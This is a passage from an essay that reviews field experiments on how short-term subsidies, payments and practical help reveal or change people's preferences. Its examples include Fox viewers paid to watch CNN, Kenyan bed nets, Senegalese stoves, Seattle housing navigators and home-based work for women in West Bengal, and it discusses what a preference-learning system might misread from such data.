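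The same offer might have less effect today. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) reports that Facebook has since made news less visible.

### Paid to watch CNN

The political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla recruited 763 regular viewers of Fox News, the conservative television channel, and paid a randomly chosen group to watch its rival CNN for 30 days in 2020. In an interview with Picot in *Priority Theme Spotlight*, they said they found that the networks report information selectively, depending on whether it helps their side. The viewers who switched learned things that Fox had left out, and their political attitudes became more moderate.

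The switch was incomplete. The researchers didn't tell people to stop watching Fox, and the fact-checking site Truth or Fiction points out that participants could have recorded Fox to watch later. When the payments ended, most viewers went back to Fox, and most of the changes in their views faded.

The Fox viewers changed what they watched during the trial and what they believed, but mostly not what they chose to watch later. These three outcomes are easy to confuse. A preference learner that used only viewing data from the paid month would have wrongly classified them as CNN viewers. One that relied on a survey at the end of the month might have wrongly predicted that their new opinions would change what they watched.

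The viewers' return to Fox also makes the Beijing students' continued reading harder to dismiss as an after-effect of being paid. If paying people to follow an unfamiliar news source were enough to create a habit, the Fox viewers should have stayed with CNN. The comparison is loose, though, because the students could add a few minutes of foreign news to their usual reading, while the viewers had to give up hours they might have spent on a channel they liked. Most Fox viewers also presumably had an opinion of CNN already, so they had less to discover.

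### Prompting people to choose again

People may also be following news sources they would no longer pick. In *Frictions in News Consumption*, Braghieri, Levy and Trachtman ran a five-week experiment with more than 3,000 American Facebook users. They showed some users a list of popular news pages with different slants and levels of reliability, and let them follow or unfollow each page with one click. Some users also got personalised information about the outlets' slant or reliability.

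Users who could choose their pages again made large changes even without new information, and they ended up with less slanted and more reliable sets. Information without the chance to choose again had no effect, similar to the failure of the newsletters in Beijing. The students in Beijing needed to try the new source, whereas many Facebook users only needed a convenient moment to reconsider.

This means a preference learner may be relying on an outdated list of follows, even for a person who has access to every option. The new list is also an imperfect guide, because people offered a balanced menu by a research team may think they are supposed to make a balanced choice, and they may not read the pages they follow.

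It would also be hard to tell from a later check of the list whether people still wanted the pages they had added. If they rarely revise what they follow, they will keep the new pages for the same reason they kept the old ones. A better test would remove the new pages from the lists of a random half of the users, tell those users, and see who added the pages back. Of these four experiments, only the Beijing and Fox viewer experiments give clear evidence of what people chose after the encouragement or payment stopped.

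### From Beijing students to other constrained people

Chen and Yang's students are unusual among people with constrained access to information. More than four in five attended one of China's most selective and liberal universities. Chen and Yang note that such students are curious and good with technology, which may have made the effects larger than they would be for other Chinese citizens. But many also came from privileged families and were already well informed, which may have made the effects smaller.

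Differences within the sample somewhat support the second possibility. Access and encouragement changed knowledge and attitudes more among students from poorer households and students whose parents weren't members of the Communist Party. These students may have had fewer other ways to get uncensored news. Chen and Yang advise caution about these differences because they compared many subgroups.

The students' constraint was also fairly mild. Some tools for getting around the firewall were free, and nearly one in five of the students recruited already used one. A low opinion of something they had never tried seems to have held most of the others back. Other people face different obstacles. Ruth might need only a fish counter in her town if she remembered loving fish as a child, but a few weeks of vouchers would not help her for long if she couldn't afford fish.

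Fear could also matter much more elsewhere than it did among these students, who showed little sign of it. They had agreed to have their browsing logged, yet 77 percent of the men and 62 percent of the women who took part used the tool to look at pornography at least once. A $2.50 quiz would be a poor test of interest for people who expected punishment for reading a banned newspaper, and it would be wrong to encourage them to take that risk just to learn their preferences.

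The experiment is therefore strong evidence against a general rule that people who ignore a free option don't want it. We can't infer from it how many people in another group would take up an option after trying it. That number can be very small, as it was among the Fox viewers.

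## Subsidised trials and learning by using new technologies

The students in Beijing could try foreign news for free, but most new options cost money. People with little money have a good reason not to spend it on a product they may not like. Governments and charities therefore often subsidise new products for a short time, and economists have run randomised trials to see what people buy once the subsidy ends.

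### What a cheap trial can do to later demand

Economists call a product an experience good if people can learn what it is worth to them only by using it. Suppose the supermarket in Ruth's town starts selling a weekly box of fresh fish for 6. The box is worth 10 to a quarter of households and 2 to the rest, but no household knows which group it belongs to. Each expects the box to be worth the average, $\tfrac14 \times 10 + \tfrac34 \times 2 = 4$, which is less than the price, so none buys it.

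If a charity lowers the price to 3 for one week, every household buys a box. When the price returns to 6, the quarter of households that discovered they love fish keep buying it. Nobody could have detected these households from the earlier sales figures, which were zero.

A trial can also reduce demand. If every household had expected the box to be worth 8, they would all have bought it at 6 without a subsidy. After trying it, three-quarters of them would stop. The supermarket would lose sales, but those households would no longer be paying 6 a week for something worth 2 to them.

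Suppose each box costs 6 to supply. Trial boxes for 100 households cost 600 but are worth only 400 to them, so the trial loses 200. Afterwards, 25 households gain 4 a week each, which recovers the loss in two weeks. A household that thought ahead could do a similar calculation. Buying one box at full price loses 2 on average, but it gives the household a one in four chance of gaining 4 in every later week.

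Dupas (2014), in *Short-Run Subsidies and Long-Run Adoption of New Health Products*, points out that this reason to experiment disappears if people expect the later price to be unaffordable, or if they expect the product to become free, since they would then take it anyway. So a household that can afford the fish only once gains nothing from finding out whether it likes fish. Poor people may know less about their own tastes partly because the knowledge would be of little use to them.

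The main worry about subsidised trials is price anchoring, in which people treat a price they have seen before as the normal one and resent paying more. Suppose that each unit above the remembered price of 3 feels like an extra cost of $k$. A household that values the fish at 10 will then pay 6 for it only if

$$10 > 6 + 3k$$

which means that $k$ has to be less than 4/3. If $k$ is 1.5, nobody buys fish after the trial, even though a quarter of households have just discovered that they love it.

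### Bed nets in Kenya

Dupas compared the two effects in a part of western Kenya where malaria spreads all year. In 2007, her team offered 1,120 households a new bed net treated with long-lasting insecticide. It was sturdier and more comfortable than the nets people knew, and nobody could buy it outside the experiment. Each household got a voucher, valid for three months, for a net at a randomly chosen price from zero to $3.80 (about two days' pay for casual farm work).

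| Price on the voucher | Share of households that got the net |
|---|---|
| Free | 97.5% |
| $0.60 | 70% |
| $1.40 | 55% |
| Just over $1.50 | About 30% |
| $3.80 | 7% |

The households that refused the net at high prices were still interested in using one. Among the households that got a net, use didn't depend on what they had paid, and it was above 90 percent after a year. *Subsidies for Health Products* (Dupas, 2013) describes a similar result from an experiment that Dupas and Jessica Cohen ran at Kenyan prenatal clinics. Raising the price of a net from zero to 60 cents cut the share of women who took one from 99 to 39 percent. But about 60 percent of the women who had a net used it, whatever the price. So the women who took a net only because it was cheap must have used it about as much as the women who would have paid more.

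A year after the first vouchers, Dupas returned to four of the six areas and offered every household another net for $2.30. Among households first offered a net for more than about $0.75, 13.7 percent bought another. The rate was about 7 percentage points higher among households first offered a lower price, though it should have been lower if anchoring were the stronger effect.

The difference is only marginally significant, with a 95 percent confidence interval from just below zero to about 15 points. But the subsidised households were at a disadvantage in this comparison, because most of them already owned one of these nets, which last four to five years, while most of the others were deciding whether to buy their first. By the end, the heavily subsidised households were three times as likely to own two.

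During the first offer, a household was also 22 percentage points more likely to buy the net if all the participating households within 500 metres had received large subsidies than if none had. People had probably heard from their neighbours that the net was good. A year later, households with many subsidised neighbours were less likely to buy, although this estimate is less certain. Dupas attributes this to the nets nearby, which had reduced malaria and so made another net less useful. A preference learner could easily mistake the lower demand for a loss of interest.

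### How Dupas separates learning from anchoring

The higher purchases show only that learning outweighed anchoring, so Dupas used a model to estimate the size of each. A household buys a net if

$$E(m)\,\gamma\,v > \varepsilon + a\,p + f(p, p_r)$$

Here $E(m)$ is the household's belief about the net's quality, $\gamma$ is the local risk of malaria, and $v$ is how much one more net would help. On the right-hand side, $p$ is the price in Kenyan shillings, $a$ is how much a shilling matters to the household, and $\varepsilon$ covers everything else that makes it more or less reluctant to buy. The last term, $f$, is the anchoring effect, which makes the household less willing to buy when the price is above the price $p_r$ it faced the year before, and more willing, by a smaller amount, when the price is below $p_r$.

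The random prices help separate the effects because a household that paid 50 shillings and one that paid 150 both have a year of experience but remember different prices. Dupas also uses the number of subsidised neighbours, which changes the risk of malaria without changing the price a household remembers.

In the estimates, the household's belief about quality starts at 2.42 and rises by about 1.0 after a year with the net. Dividing that increase by $a$ (0.0219) gives 46 shillings, so learning increased demand about as much as a 30 percent price cut. Less than a third of the increase came from features that people notice at once and can describe to neighbours, such as comfort, and the rest came from a year of use.

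Dupas found no significant anchoring, but her estimate does not rule it out. For a household that got its first net for free, the best estimate of the anchoring penalty at 150 shillings is 0.36, about a third of the gain from learning. At the upper end of the 95 percent range, the penalty would be about 0.9, which would cancel most or all of that gain.

The result for learning also depends on assumptions. Dupas assumed that a second net is worth 85 percent as much as the first. If it were worth just as much, the estimated effect of a year's use would be much smaller. She notes that healthier families may have earned more, and the model would count their extra spending as learning. It would also count habit as learning. Growing used to sleeping under a good net is taste formation, which these data can't distinguish from taste discovery.

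The design may also have weakened anchoring. The first vouchers showed the full retail price next to the discount, and people could see that their neighbours had been offered different prices. Many real programmes do the same, but a programme that hands out a product without showing a price might have a different effect.

### Three medicines in Uganda

Fischer, Karlan and colleagues (2019), in *Short-term subsidies and seller type*, looked for anchoring using products that differed in how much people still had to learn about them. Sellers went door to door in 120 villages in northern Uganda with one of three medicines. They gave it away in half of the villages and sold it in the other half. About ten weeks later, a different company offered the same medicines for sale in all the villages.

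| Medicine | What a trial could teach | Change in later purchase rate after free distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Panadol, a painkiller | Very little, since nearly everyone knew it | −9.1 points |
| Elyzole, a deworming drug | Mostly that it has unpleasant side effects | −12.0 points |
| Zinkid, a zinc treatment for children's diarrhoea | That a little-known treatment works | −5.3 points (not significant) |

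Panadol is the clearest test, because experience could hardly have changed anyone's opinion of it. Households given Panadol had no more of it left than households offered it for sale, so they weren't just using up their supplies. The three results are in the order the theory predicts, with the largest fall for the drug that people would like less after trying it. But the differences between the medicines were not statistically significant.

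The evidence for anchoring is suggestive at best. The sellers tried only once to find each household, and they reached 2,887 of the original 5,667 both times. If we count everyone they missed as a non-buyer, the fall is significant only for the three medicines combined. Fischer and colleagues also had no data on what people bought in shops. Someone who had tried a medicine for free and liked it might have bought more at a clinic.

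Another possibility, which the villagers' own explanations suggest, is that some people wanted the medicine as much as ever but were waiting for the next free packet. Among people who didn't buy the second time, 10.4 percent of those in the free villages said it was because they or someone they knew had been given the product before, compared with 2.2 percent in the other villages. In a later survey, people in the free villages were 13 percentage points more likely to expect free health products in future. This was a reasonable expectation, since the area had a long history of free distributions.

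Neither experiment found that receiving a free product made people less likely to buy other products. In Uganda, households that had received free medicine were about as likely as others to buy a new water purifier, though the estimate was imprecise. In Kenya, recipients of free nets were slightly more likely than others to buy a half-price water disinfectant, but the difference was not statistically significant.

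### What people notice while using something

Dupas expects one-off subsidies to work best when people underestimate a product and have time to see what it does. Water disinfectant meets neither condition. The taste of chlorine is obvious from the first glass, but a bottle lasts only about a month, too short for a mother to tell whether her children have been ill less often. In another Kenyan experiment, one free bottle had no effect on whether families were using disinfectant two years later. Repeated free trials seemed to increase later use.

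Trying several bottles instead of one is like trying ten fish dinners instead of one in the bandit example. When something has immediate drawbacks and slow benefits, a short trial makes it seem worse than it is. From one bottle, a person can learn accurately how the product tastes but almost nothing about whether it is good for her.

The evidence on deworming pills is harder to interpret. When a school programme in Kenya introduced a small fee after offering the pills for free, the share of children treated fell from 75 to 19 percent. We can't be sure that anchoring caused the drop, because nobody knows how many families would have paid if they had never had free pills. Dupas suspects that more than 19 percent would have. The pills cause nausea for a few days, and much of their benefit goes to other children, who are less likely to catch worms. Families may have learned, correctly, that the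 pills were not worth the fee to them. In that case, their refusal would be good evidence of their own preferences, but not of whether the government should pay for the pills.

What people learn from a trial also depends on how much money, time and effort it takes to keep using the product. Older bed nets needed new insecticide every six months, which few households applied, but the nets in the Kenyan experiment didn't need any. The economists Rema Hanna, Esther Duflo and Michael Greenstone followed households in the Indian state of Orissa that had received heavily subsidised stoves designed to reduce smoke. These stoves needed much more attention than the nets. They reduced the smoke people breathed in during the first year, but not after that. Many households used them irregularly, didn't maintain them properly, and gradually used them less.

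A researcher who surveyed families at the end of the first year might have concluded that they had discovered a lasting preference for the new stoves. The later decline in use doesn't prove that they disliked the stoves, since a family may like a stove that works and stop using it when the chimney is blocked. To test whether disrepair was the reason, a researcher could repair the stoves of a random half of the households and see whether those families went back to using them.

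### Six years after a free stove

Bensch and Peters (2019), in *One-off subsidies and long-run adoption*, report better results with a simpler stove in rural Senegal. It is portable, needs no maintenance, and cuts the wood needed for cooking by about 40 percent. In 2009 they gave the stove to 98 randomly chosen households out of 253. Almost all used it regularly, and half were still doing so after three and a half years, which is about as long as the stove lasts.

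In 2015, when most of the free stoves had worn out, Bensch and Peters measured how much each household would pay for a new one. Each household named the highest price it would pay. The researchers then drew a price at random, and every household that had bid at least that much could buy the stove at that price. A bid can't change the price, so people have no reason to understate or exaggerate what the stove is worth to them.

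Households that had received a free stove bid about 15 percent more than the others. The difference was not statistically significant, but the results rule out a drop of more than 8 to 15 percent. Any anchoring on a price of zero was therefore small or offset by learning. This is a stronger test than the Kenyan one in one respect, because most households were bidding to replace a stove they had used until it wore out rather than to add a second.

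Anyone judging demand from purchase records would have greatly underestimated it. Charities had sold cheap stoves in three of the twelve villages. In the other nine, only one household reported owning a stove of this type that it had bought itself. Yet the average bid was about $11, and more than two-thirds of households bid more than the $9 that the stove cost in towns 5 to 20 kilometres away. Many villagers didn't know that they could buy it there.

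Most people who had used the stove for years would have bought another if someone had brought it to the village, but a learner that saw only purchases would have concluded that they had decided it wasn't worth replacing. Households that had never had a free stove also made high bids, so lack of experience was probably not the main barrier to sales, and a trial without a supplier would have changed little.

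Supply can be a problem even when a product is popular. IDinsight, a research organisation, studied demand for airtight grain bags in Kenya and advised the seller to cut the price. Other projects then made the bags better known, and soon there were too few to meet demand.

In Uganda, David Levine and colleagues tested a sales offer that dealt with several obstacles at once. People could try a fuel-saving stove for free, return it if they didn't like it, and pay in instalments if they kept it. About half of those who got this offer bought the stove, compared with only around one in twenty of those who had to pay the full price immediately. This was a much larger increase than the free stoves produced in Senegal, but because the trial and the purchase were part of the same offer, it shows how to sell a first stove, not whether people would replace it. The instalments may also have mattered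 as much as the trial.

### Fertiliser and what friends learn

The government of Mozambique ran a subsidy programme for maize farmers in the 2010–11 season. In *Subsidies and the African Green Revolution*, Carter, Laajaj and Yang (2021) followed 514 of those farmers for two more years. About half had won a lottery for a single-use voucher that took 73 percent off a $117 package of fertiliser and improved seed. Two-thirds of the farmers had not used fertiliser in the previous ten years.

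In a related experiment, Carter, Laajaj and Yang (2016) found that a voucher of this kind raised fertiliser use on maize by 13.8 percentage points in the season when it was valid. The 2021 study found that the effect on fertiliser use shrank after the subsidy ended but persisted. Maize yields were 23 percent higher among voucher winners in the subsidised season, and still about 19 percent higher in the next two. Winners did not go on using significantly more improved seed, perhaps because they already knew more about seed than about fertiliser.

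Farmers who named at least two voucher winners among the people they talked to about agriculture changed little during the subsidised season, but over the next two years they used more fertiliser and their yields rose by around half. They also came to expect higher yields from the package. Learning from the winners is a much more plausible explanation than extra income, because these farmers' own harvests had not increased significantly in the first season.

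This affects how we should judge the cost of a trial. Carter and colleagues estimate that the programme's benefits were 1.8 times its costs if we count only the winners' gains in the first season, and 19.8 times if we add the later years and the gains to the farmers' friends. Anyone who checked only whether the people who got a subsidy bought more that year would have missed most of what people learned from the trial.

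What the farmers learned was mainly how well fertiliser works, not whether they enjoy using it. They presumably wanted bigger harvests all along.

### One bag that changed what farmers planted

Airtight storage bags reduce the amount of grain that farmers in Uganda lose to insects after the harvest. In *Subsidies for Agricultural Technology Adoption*, Omotilewa, Ricker-Gilbert and Ainembabazi (2019) ran an experiment with 1,200 smallholders to test whether a free bag would lead farmers to buy more. Households that got a free bag were more likely to buy another at the commercial price than households that knew just as much about the bags but had not been given one. Omotilewa, in *The Adoption and Impacts of Improved Storage Technology Among Smallholder Farm Households*, reports a difference of 5.2 percentage points. The likelihood of buying a bag also rose by 3.4 points among households in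 the same villages that had not received one.

Both groups had heard about the bags, so the 5.2-point effect came from having one. The effect is small, and a free bag clearly didn't lead most farmers to buy one.

The bags also changed what households planted, which nobody had subsidised. Households given access to them became 10 percentage points more likely to plant high-yielding hybrid maize, which insects damage more easily in storage. Some farmers had apparently avoided hybrid maize because they couldn't store it safely. Their planting records would have suggested a preference for traditional maize, and offering them more hybrid seed might not have corrected that impression, because they would still have had no safe way to store the crop.

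In a randomised trial in Ethiopia published in 2025, by contrast, households that received a free bag were no more likely to buy bags later, although their food security improved quickly. A small partial subsidy raised the share of households adopting the bags from 11 to 67 percent. The improvement in food security suggests that households found the free bags useful, so price is a better explanation for why they didn't buy more.

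### Subsidised trips to find work

People can also try out a way of earning a living. In northwestern Bangladesh, work is scarce and many families go hungry in the months before the rice harvest, yet many send nobody to look for work elsewhere. In 2008, the economists Gharad Bryan, Shyamal Chowdhury and Mushfiq Mobarak offered randomly chosen households about $8.50, roughly the cost of a bus ticket, if someone went. The offer led 22 percent of households to send a migrant, and the migrants' families at home consumed more.

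The offer wasn't repeated for these households, but they remained 8 to 10 percentage points more likely than others to send a migrant one and three years later. Carter and colleagues cite this study and the Kenyan bed net study as earlier evidence that a temporary subsidy can have lasting effects. People may have stayed home before partly because a failed trip is a disaster for a family with no savings. If so, staying was a sensible choice but weak evidence that they preferred life in the village.

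It is less clear what the returning migrants had discovered. They may have learned that they could find work, or met an employer who would take them back. Neither means they liked being away. A family that sends someone to the city every year might still prefer a job in the village if there were one.

The programme did worse when it grew. A large randomised evaluation in 2017, when the charity Evidence Action was running it, found that the offer no longer increased migration, and the charity closed the programme in 2019. Later research suggests that loan officers gave many of the loans to people who were planning to migrate anyway. The result is weak evidence on whether a first trip changes later choices, because the offer didn't cause more people to take one. But using subsidised trials to learn about preferences carries a similar risk, since staff or algorithms with take-up targets will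 tend to pick the people who need the least persuading.

### Wanting a product and being able to pay for it

In Mozambique, only 41 percent of the voucher winners used their vouchers. Most of the others couldn't pay their $32 share of the price, even though the programme had accepted only farmers who said they were able and willing to pay it. From the sales records alone, we couldn't tell the farmers who couldn't pay from farmers who didn't think fertiliser was worth having at a 73 percent discount.

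The same problem arises after a trial as when Ruth could afford the delivery service's fish on only one Friday in seven. If she now values the fish box at 10 but has only 5 left, she won't buy it for 6, and neither will a neighbour who can spare 20 but values it at 2. A learner would give both a low score for fish, and would be more confident in that score than before because both have now tried the fish.

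Researchers can choose when people have to pay. Bensch and Peters visited the villages in Senegal in November, when farmers had only begun to harvest and were short of cash. They let people pay over the next two and a half months, after the farmers had sold some of their crops, and all but six of the households that took a stove paid in full. The same people would probably have bid much less for the same stove if they had had to pay cash that day.

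Another method is to take money out of the decision. Bensch and Peters mention a study by Jagger and Jumbe that let people choose between an improved stove and a package of sugar, salt and other dry goods worth the same amount. Ruth could likewise choose between a box of fish and other groceries worth 6. If she takes the fish, we know she wants it more than anything else she could have had from the shop for 6. If she takes rice and oil, she may dislike fish, or she may need to feed her family for the week. Repeating the offer when her cupboards are full would help us tell which.

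## Field experiments that widen choices of housing and work

Many households in the subsidy experiments couldn't afford what they wanted. Money is less clearly the obstacle for families with housing vouchers in Seattle and the surrounding King County. For one group of these families, the voucher paid an average of $1,540 a month towards rent and could be used in any neighbourhood their housing authority covered. Yet about three-quarters of voucher families in the area lived where children from poor families had below-average prospects, even though some nearby neighbourhoods had similar rents and much better prospects.

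Economists have often taken such patterns to reflect preferences. Some models that infer people's tastes from where they live imply that poorer families strongly prefer poorer neighbourhoods. In *Creating Moves to Opportunity*, Bergman, Chetty and colleagues (2024) tested this by helping some low-income families move.

### Six hours of help

The first trial covered 425 low-income families who had a child under 15 and had just qualified for a voucher. The researchers ranked neighbourhoods by how much children from poor families who grew up there went on to earn, and defined roughly the top third as high-opportunity areas. Half of the families got help from "navigators" from a local nonprofit, who described these areas, helped with applications, looked for homes, talked to landlords, and paid deposits and fees. The navigators spent about six hours on each family, and the whole service cost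 $2,670 per family. Families could still use their vouchers in other areas, but without this help.

With the help, 53.2 percent of families moved to a high-opportunity area, compared with 15.4 percent without it. About 87 percent of each group found a home, so the programme changed where families lived but not whether they could use their vouchers.

Before the trial, more than 70 percent of families had said they would feel good about moving to at least one of three named districts that contained many high-opportunity areas. In this group, 18 percent of families without help moved to a high-opportunity area, compared with 53 percent of those with help. Among families who hadn't felt good about any of the three districts, the figures were 9 percent and 53 percent. A preference learner that relied on the survey would have predicted that the second group would be much less likely to move, even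 with help.

### Which part of the help mattered

In a second trial, with 287 families, Bergman and colleagues separated the parts of the programme:

| What families got besides the voucher | Cost per family | Moved to a high-opportunity area |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | | 12.5% |
| Information and money | $340 | 21.4% |
| Information, money and a little search help | $630 | 26.3% |
| The full service | $2,690 | 53.3% |

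The increase from information and money alone was not statistically significant, although the money equaled nearly a month's income for a typical family that moved. Most of the overall increase came from adding personal help with the search. But no group got search help without the information and money, so the trial doesn't show whether search help alone would be enough.

Landlords were part of the barrier. In the first trial, 47 percent of the families who received help and moved to a high-opportunity area found their home through a navigator who introduced them to a landlord. Most families in the group that got a little help with their search received no such introductions.

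The researchers also held 251 long interviews. In the first trial, half of the families they interviewed had been homeless at some point, and landlords had repeatedly turned many of them down, mostly because of bad credit. Fewer than 3 percent described the programme as a way of finding out that better areas existed. Among those who moved to a better area, 73 percent said the navigators had made the search simpler or quicker. One mother, Deanne, said that without the programme she wouldn't have had "the courage to even apply for this house".

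Deanne sounds like the poor person Sen describes, who lacks the courage to desire what luckier people desire easily. This may be why families who hadn't felt good about these areas moved there as often as the others. Some of them may have said they weren't keen because they had little hope of getting in.

### Who stayed, and how they felt

Three years later, among families who had found a home with their voucher and still had the voucher, 58.6 percent of those who had been helped lived in high-opportunity areas, compared with 22.4 percent of the others. The gap had shrunk from about 44 points to 36, but that change could be due to chance. The navigators' support ended two weeks after a family moved in, so it can't explain why families stayed.

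However, the vouchers continued to cover the higher rents, and moving again takes effort, so a family might stay in a neighbourhood it only half likes. The inertia that may keep people in poor neighbourhoods can also keep them in better ones.

Bergman and colleagues asked 130 families how satisfied they were with their new neighbourhood, on average six months after the move. Among families who had received help, 64.2 percent were "very satisfied", compared with 45.5 percent of the control group. The difference falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. It was larger among families who had moved at least 280 days earlier (71 percent against 42 percent), so the excitement of a new home probably doesn't fully explain it.

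Families might also have moved because they hardly cared where they lived, so a small push was enough. Bergman and colleagues answer that, if so, a month's income should also have been enough to get most of them to move, and moving should have made little difference to their satisfaction. The first point is stronger because the satisfaction figures are imprecise.

The effect may be smaller elsewhere. Lubell, Gubits and colleagues (2025), in *Rapid Cycle Evaluation Report*, describe early results from a federal trial of similar services. Almost 24 percent of families offered the services moved to an opportunity area, compared with 4 percent of the control group. The Metropolitan Council, a regional government in Minnesota that is taking part, reports that the federal housing department decided to end enrolment and data collection in June 2026 instead of April 2028. This leaves less time to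 see which families stay in opportunity areas.

### What Baltimore families came to look for

The Seattle trials measured where families lived, but not how their idea of a good home changed. Darrah and DeLuca (2014) studied that change in *Living Here Has Changed My Whole Perspective*, which looked at Baltimore, where a lawsuit over segregated public housing had led to a voucher programme. Families had to use the voucher in a low-poverty, racially mixed neighbourhood for at least a year, and could then use it anywhere. On average, they moved from neighbourhoods with a poverty rate of 33 percent to ones with a rate of 8 percent.

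Darrah and DeLuca interviewed 88 people who had moved with the programme and 22 who had signed up but not yet moved. Some movers said they would originally have preferred to use the voucher in the city, but after living in the suburbs they wanted to stay. They had come to care more about quiet, good schools and racial diversity. Before the move, many had judged a home mainly by the flat or house itself, because they stayed indoors to avoid violence. Some had never considered certain neighbourhoods because they knew nothing about them.

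Some of this looks like taste discovery. A mother who sees her child learn more in a new school has found out something about the school, and may have wanted a good education for the child all along. Growing comfortable with the quiet of a suburb looks more like taste formation. Both could easily have happened in the same year.

The interviews can't show how common either process was, because people described their old preferences from memory and no comparable group was randomly assigned to stay in the city. Counsellors had also shown families pictures of suburban neighbourhoods, told them success stories and visited them for two years after the move, so the new preferences may partly result from the counselling. On the other hand, this was the only rent assistance open to most poor families in Baltimore at the time, so many participants may have joined for the rent money and not because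 they already wanted to live in a suburb.

Of the 88 movers, 19 percent had gone back to the city, and another 6 percent had gone back and then left again, often for the schools. Even a return is hard to interpret as a preference. In Moving to Opportunity, an earlier federal experiment, fewer than a quarter of the families who had moved to low-poverty areas with the programme's help were still in one four to seven years later. Edin, DeLuca and Owens (2012), in *Constrained Compliance*, review evidence that these families had wanted to live in such areas, and attribute the result to the voucher rules, the housing market and the ways families had learned to cope with extreme poverty.

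### Paid work at home in West Bengal

Women who stay out of paid work are another group whose constraints are easy to mistake for preferences. In *Bringing Work Home*, Ho, Jalota and Karandikar (2025) recruited women who neither had a job nor were training for one, from 1,670 households in and around Kolkata. They didn't mention work while recruiting, to avoid attracting only women who were looking for it. Sixty-nine percent of the women had never worked for pay, and only 36 percent said they would have the final say on whether to take a job.

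The researchers then offered 1,250 of these women a month of part-time work, mostly reading sentences aloud into a smartphone to help train speech software. A woman could earn up to about $50, or 36 percent of an average household's monthly income. The tasks and pay were the same for everyone, but the working conditions were random:

| Job offered | Share of women who started it |
|---|---|
| At an office | 15% |
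| At home, fixed hours, no children alongside | 29% |
| At home, any hours, no children alongside | 29% |
| At home, fixed hours, children alongside | 46% |
| At home, any hours, children alongside | 48% |

Of the women who were offered the office job, 85 percent never started it, even though the office was nearby and had only female staff, and the researchers paid for transport. Working at home roughly doubled the share who started, and being able to look after children at the same time raised it by another 16 to 19 percentage points. Choosing their own hours made no difference. Someone who saw only the group offered the office job might have concluded that most of these women didn't want paid work.

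Higher pay would probably have done much less. In a related experiment in Mumbai, Jalota and Ho raised the wage nearly fivefold, and the share of women who took the job rose by only 7 percentage points. But employers have a reason not to offer work at home. Women who were willing to work in the office were about 20 percent slower and 4 percent less accurate when the researchers let them work at home.

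### From home to the office

Two to three months later, Ho and colleagues offered every woman another randomly chosen job. Some of these jobs involved sewing masks or making jewellery instead of using a phone. Women whose first offer had been more flexible than their second were 5 to 6 percentage points more likely to start the second job than women who had received no first offer. This result is borderline statistically significant. For office jobs, the increase was 8 points, from 19 percent in the control group to about 27 percent. The effect was clearest among women who had never worked for pay.

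The job offers also made women's views of gender roles slightly less traditional, by 0.05 standard deviations. The whole change came from women who had started out more traditional than average, whose views shifted by a little over 0.1 standard deviations. Flexibility had also made the most difference for these women. Ho and colleagues suggest that a first job changes what these women think is acceptable, which makes a less flexible job possible.

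That explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. The women reported no more say in household decisions than before, and no improvement in wellbeing. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the women may instead have learned to trust this employer. If it had paid them on time in the first job, they might have felt safer going to its office. Having a different employer make the second offer would help separate the two explanations.

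### A job or a pressure cooker

Women without work experience may also misjudge whether they will be able to take a job. *Learning from Job Offers about Labor Supply Constraints* (Ho, Jalota and Karandikar, 2025), a companion paper on the same experiment, reports that 42 percent of the women in the treatment group said beforehand that they would take a job but didn't start it when the offer came.

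Before the second round of jobs, the researchers asked 1,524 women to choose between a job offer and a pressure cooker worth about $10. Women who chose the job but didn't start it ended up with neither. This happened to 25 percent of the control group, compared with 20 percent of the women who had received an offer in the first round.

Ho and colleagues think women were learning mainly about their families. A woman may not find out that her husband objects until there is a real job to discuss. The improvement came from better-educated women and women with their own phones, who had less reason to doubt that they could do the tasks. The improvement was the same for jobs that didn't involve a phone. These comparisons between subgroups are only suggestive.

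The improvement may be less useful than it sounds, because the researchers counted every choice of the pressure cooker as a correct prediction. Suppose a woman's husband refused the first job but would have agreed to the second. If she is too discouraged to ask him about the second job and takes the cooker, her prediction counts as correct, even though she missed a job she wanted and could have had.

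### Which changes reveal an earlier preference

Removing a practical barrier gives the best evidence of an existing preference, because people can take the option before experience of it can change their tastes. The Seattle families signed their leases before living in the new neighbourhoods. In West Bengal, many women who would not have worked in an office accepted work at home as soon as someone offered it.

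The evidence applies only to the option in the form people received it. A woman who records sentences at home while her son plays next to her hasn't shown that she would like an office job. If her husband has the final say, whether she accepts the work depends on his preferences as well as hers.

Learning about oneself reveals an earlier preference only when the person discovers something that was already true of her, as in taste discovery. Learning about one's family is different, because a woman who picks the pressure cooker over the job after learning that her husband will object may want the job as much as ever. A learner that recorded a loss of interest would again be treating a constraint as a preference, this time using data from someone who had been offered a job.

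Changes in what a household permits are the hardest to interpret. If a husband drops his objection to office work, his wife may take an office job she has wanted for years, but if her own view of what is proper has changed, the preference may be new. Ho and colleagues describe women's preference for flexible work as "malleable", but some women may have asked for work at home only because their families wouldn't allow anything else.

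At the start of the experiment, the researchers asked each woman which of the five jobs she would accept, and the answers could help here. If the extra women who later went to the office had mostly said yes to office work then, they probably already wanted it and later got permission. If they had mostly said no, either their preferences had changed or they had expected a refusal at home.

### Did the helpers steer people?

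The Seattle navigators promoted certain neighbourhoods and helped families move only to those places. This raises a moral question about whether they should have done so. It also makes the families' moves weaker evidence of their preferences, since they may have chosen those neighbourhoods just to get the help.

Results from the other groups in the trials partly answer this objection. Families in the control group were just as likely to find a home, so most of the helped families could probably have used their vouchers without following the navigators' advice. The families who got only information and money heard the same case for moving to a high-opportunity area, but few did. In interviews from the second trial, about a quarter of these families said the programme had made them keener to move to such an area, as did about a quarter of the full-service families. But 68 percent of the full-service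 families mentioned emotional support, compared with only 5 percent of those who got just information and money. Persuasion therefore doesn't explain much of the difference between the groups, although only 19 of these interviews were with full-service families.

Some people in the control group wanted the help and couldn't get it. A mother called Arya asked the housing authority to send someone with her to a leasing office, and it told her it didn't provide that service. Control families who reached high-opportunity areas on their own were also more satisfied than those who moved elsewhere, so satisfaction with these areas wasn't just gratitude to the navigators. But families who moved there without help may have been especially keen on these areas.

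The objection that families were steered is harder to answer in Baltimore, where they had to spend a year in the kind of neighbourhood the counsellors praised. A further trial in Seattle could settle much of it by giving some families the same six hours of help to find a home in any neighbourhood they liked. If about half still chose high-opportunity areas, steering would be a poor explanation. If most used the navigators to find a bigger flat near their relatives, the 53 percent figure would partly reflect where the help was offered.

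## Supermarket entry into food deserts and other natural experiments

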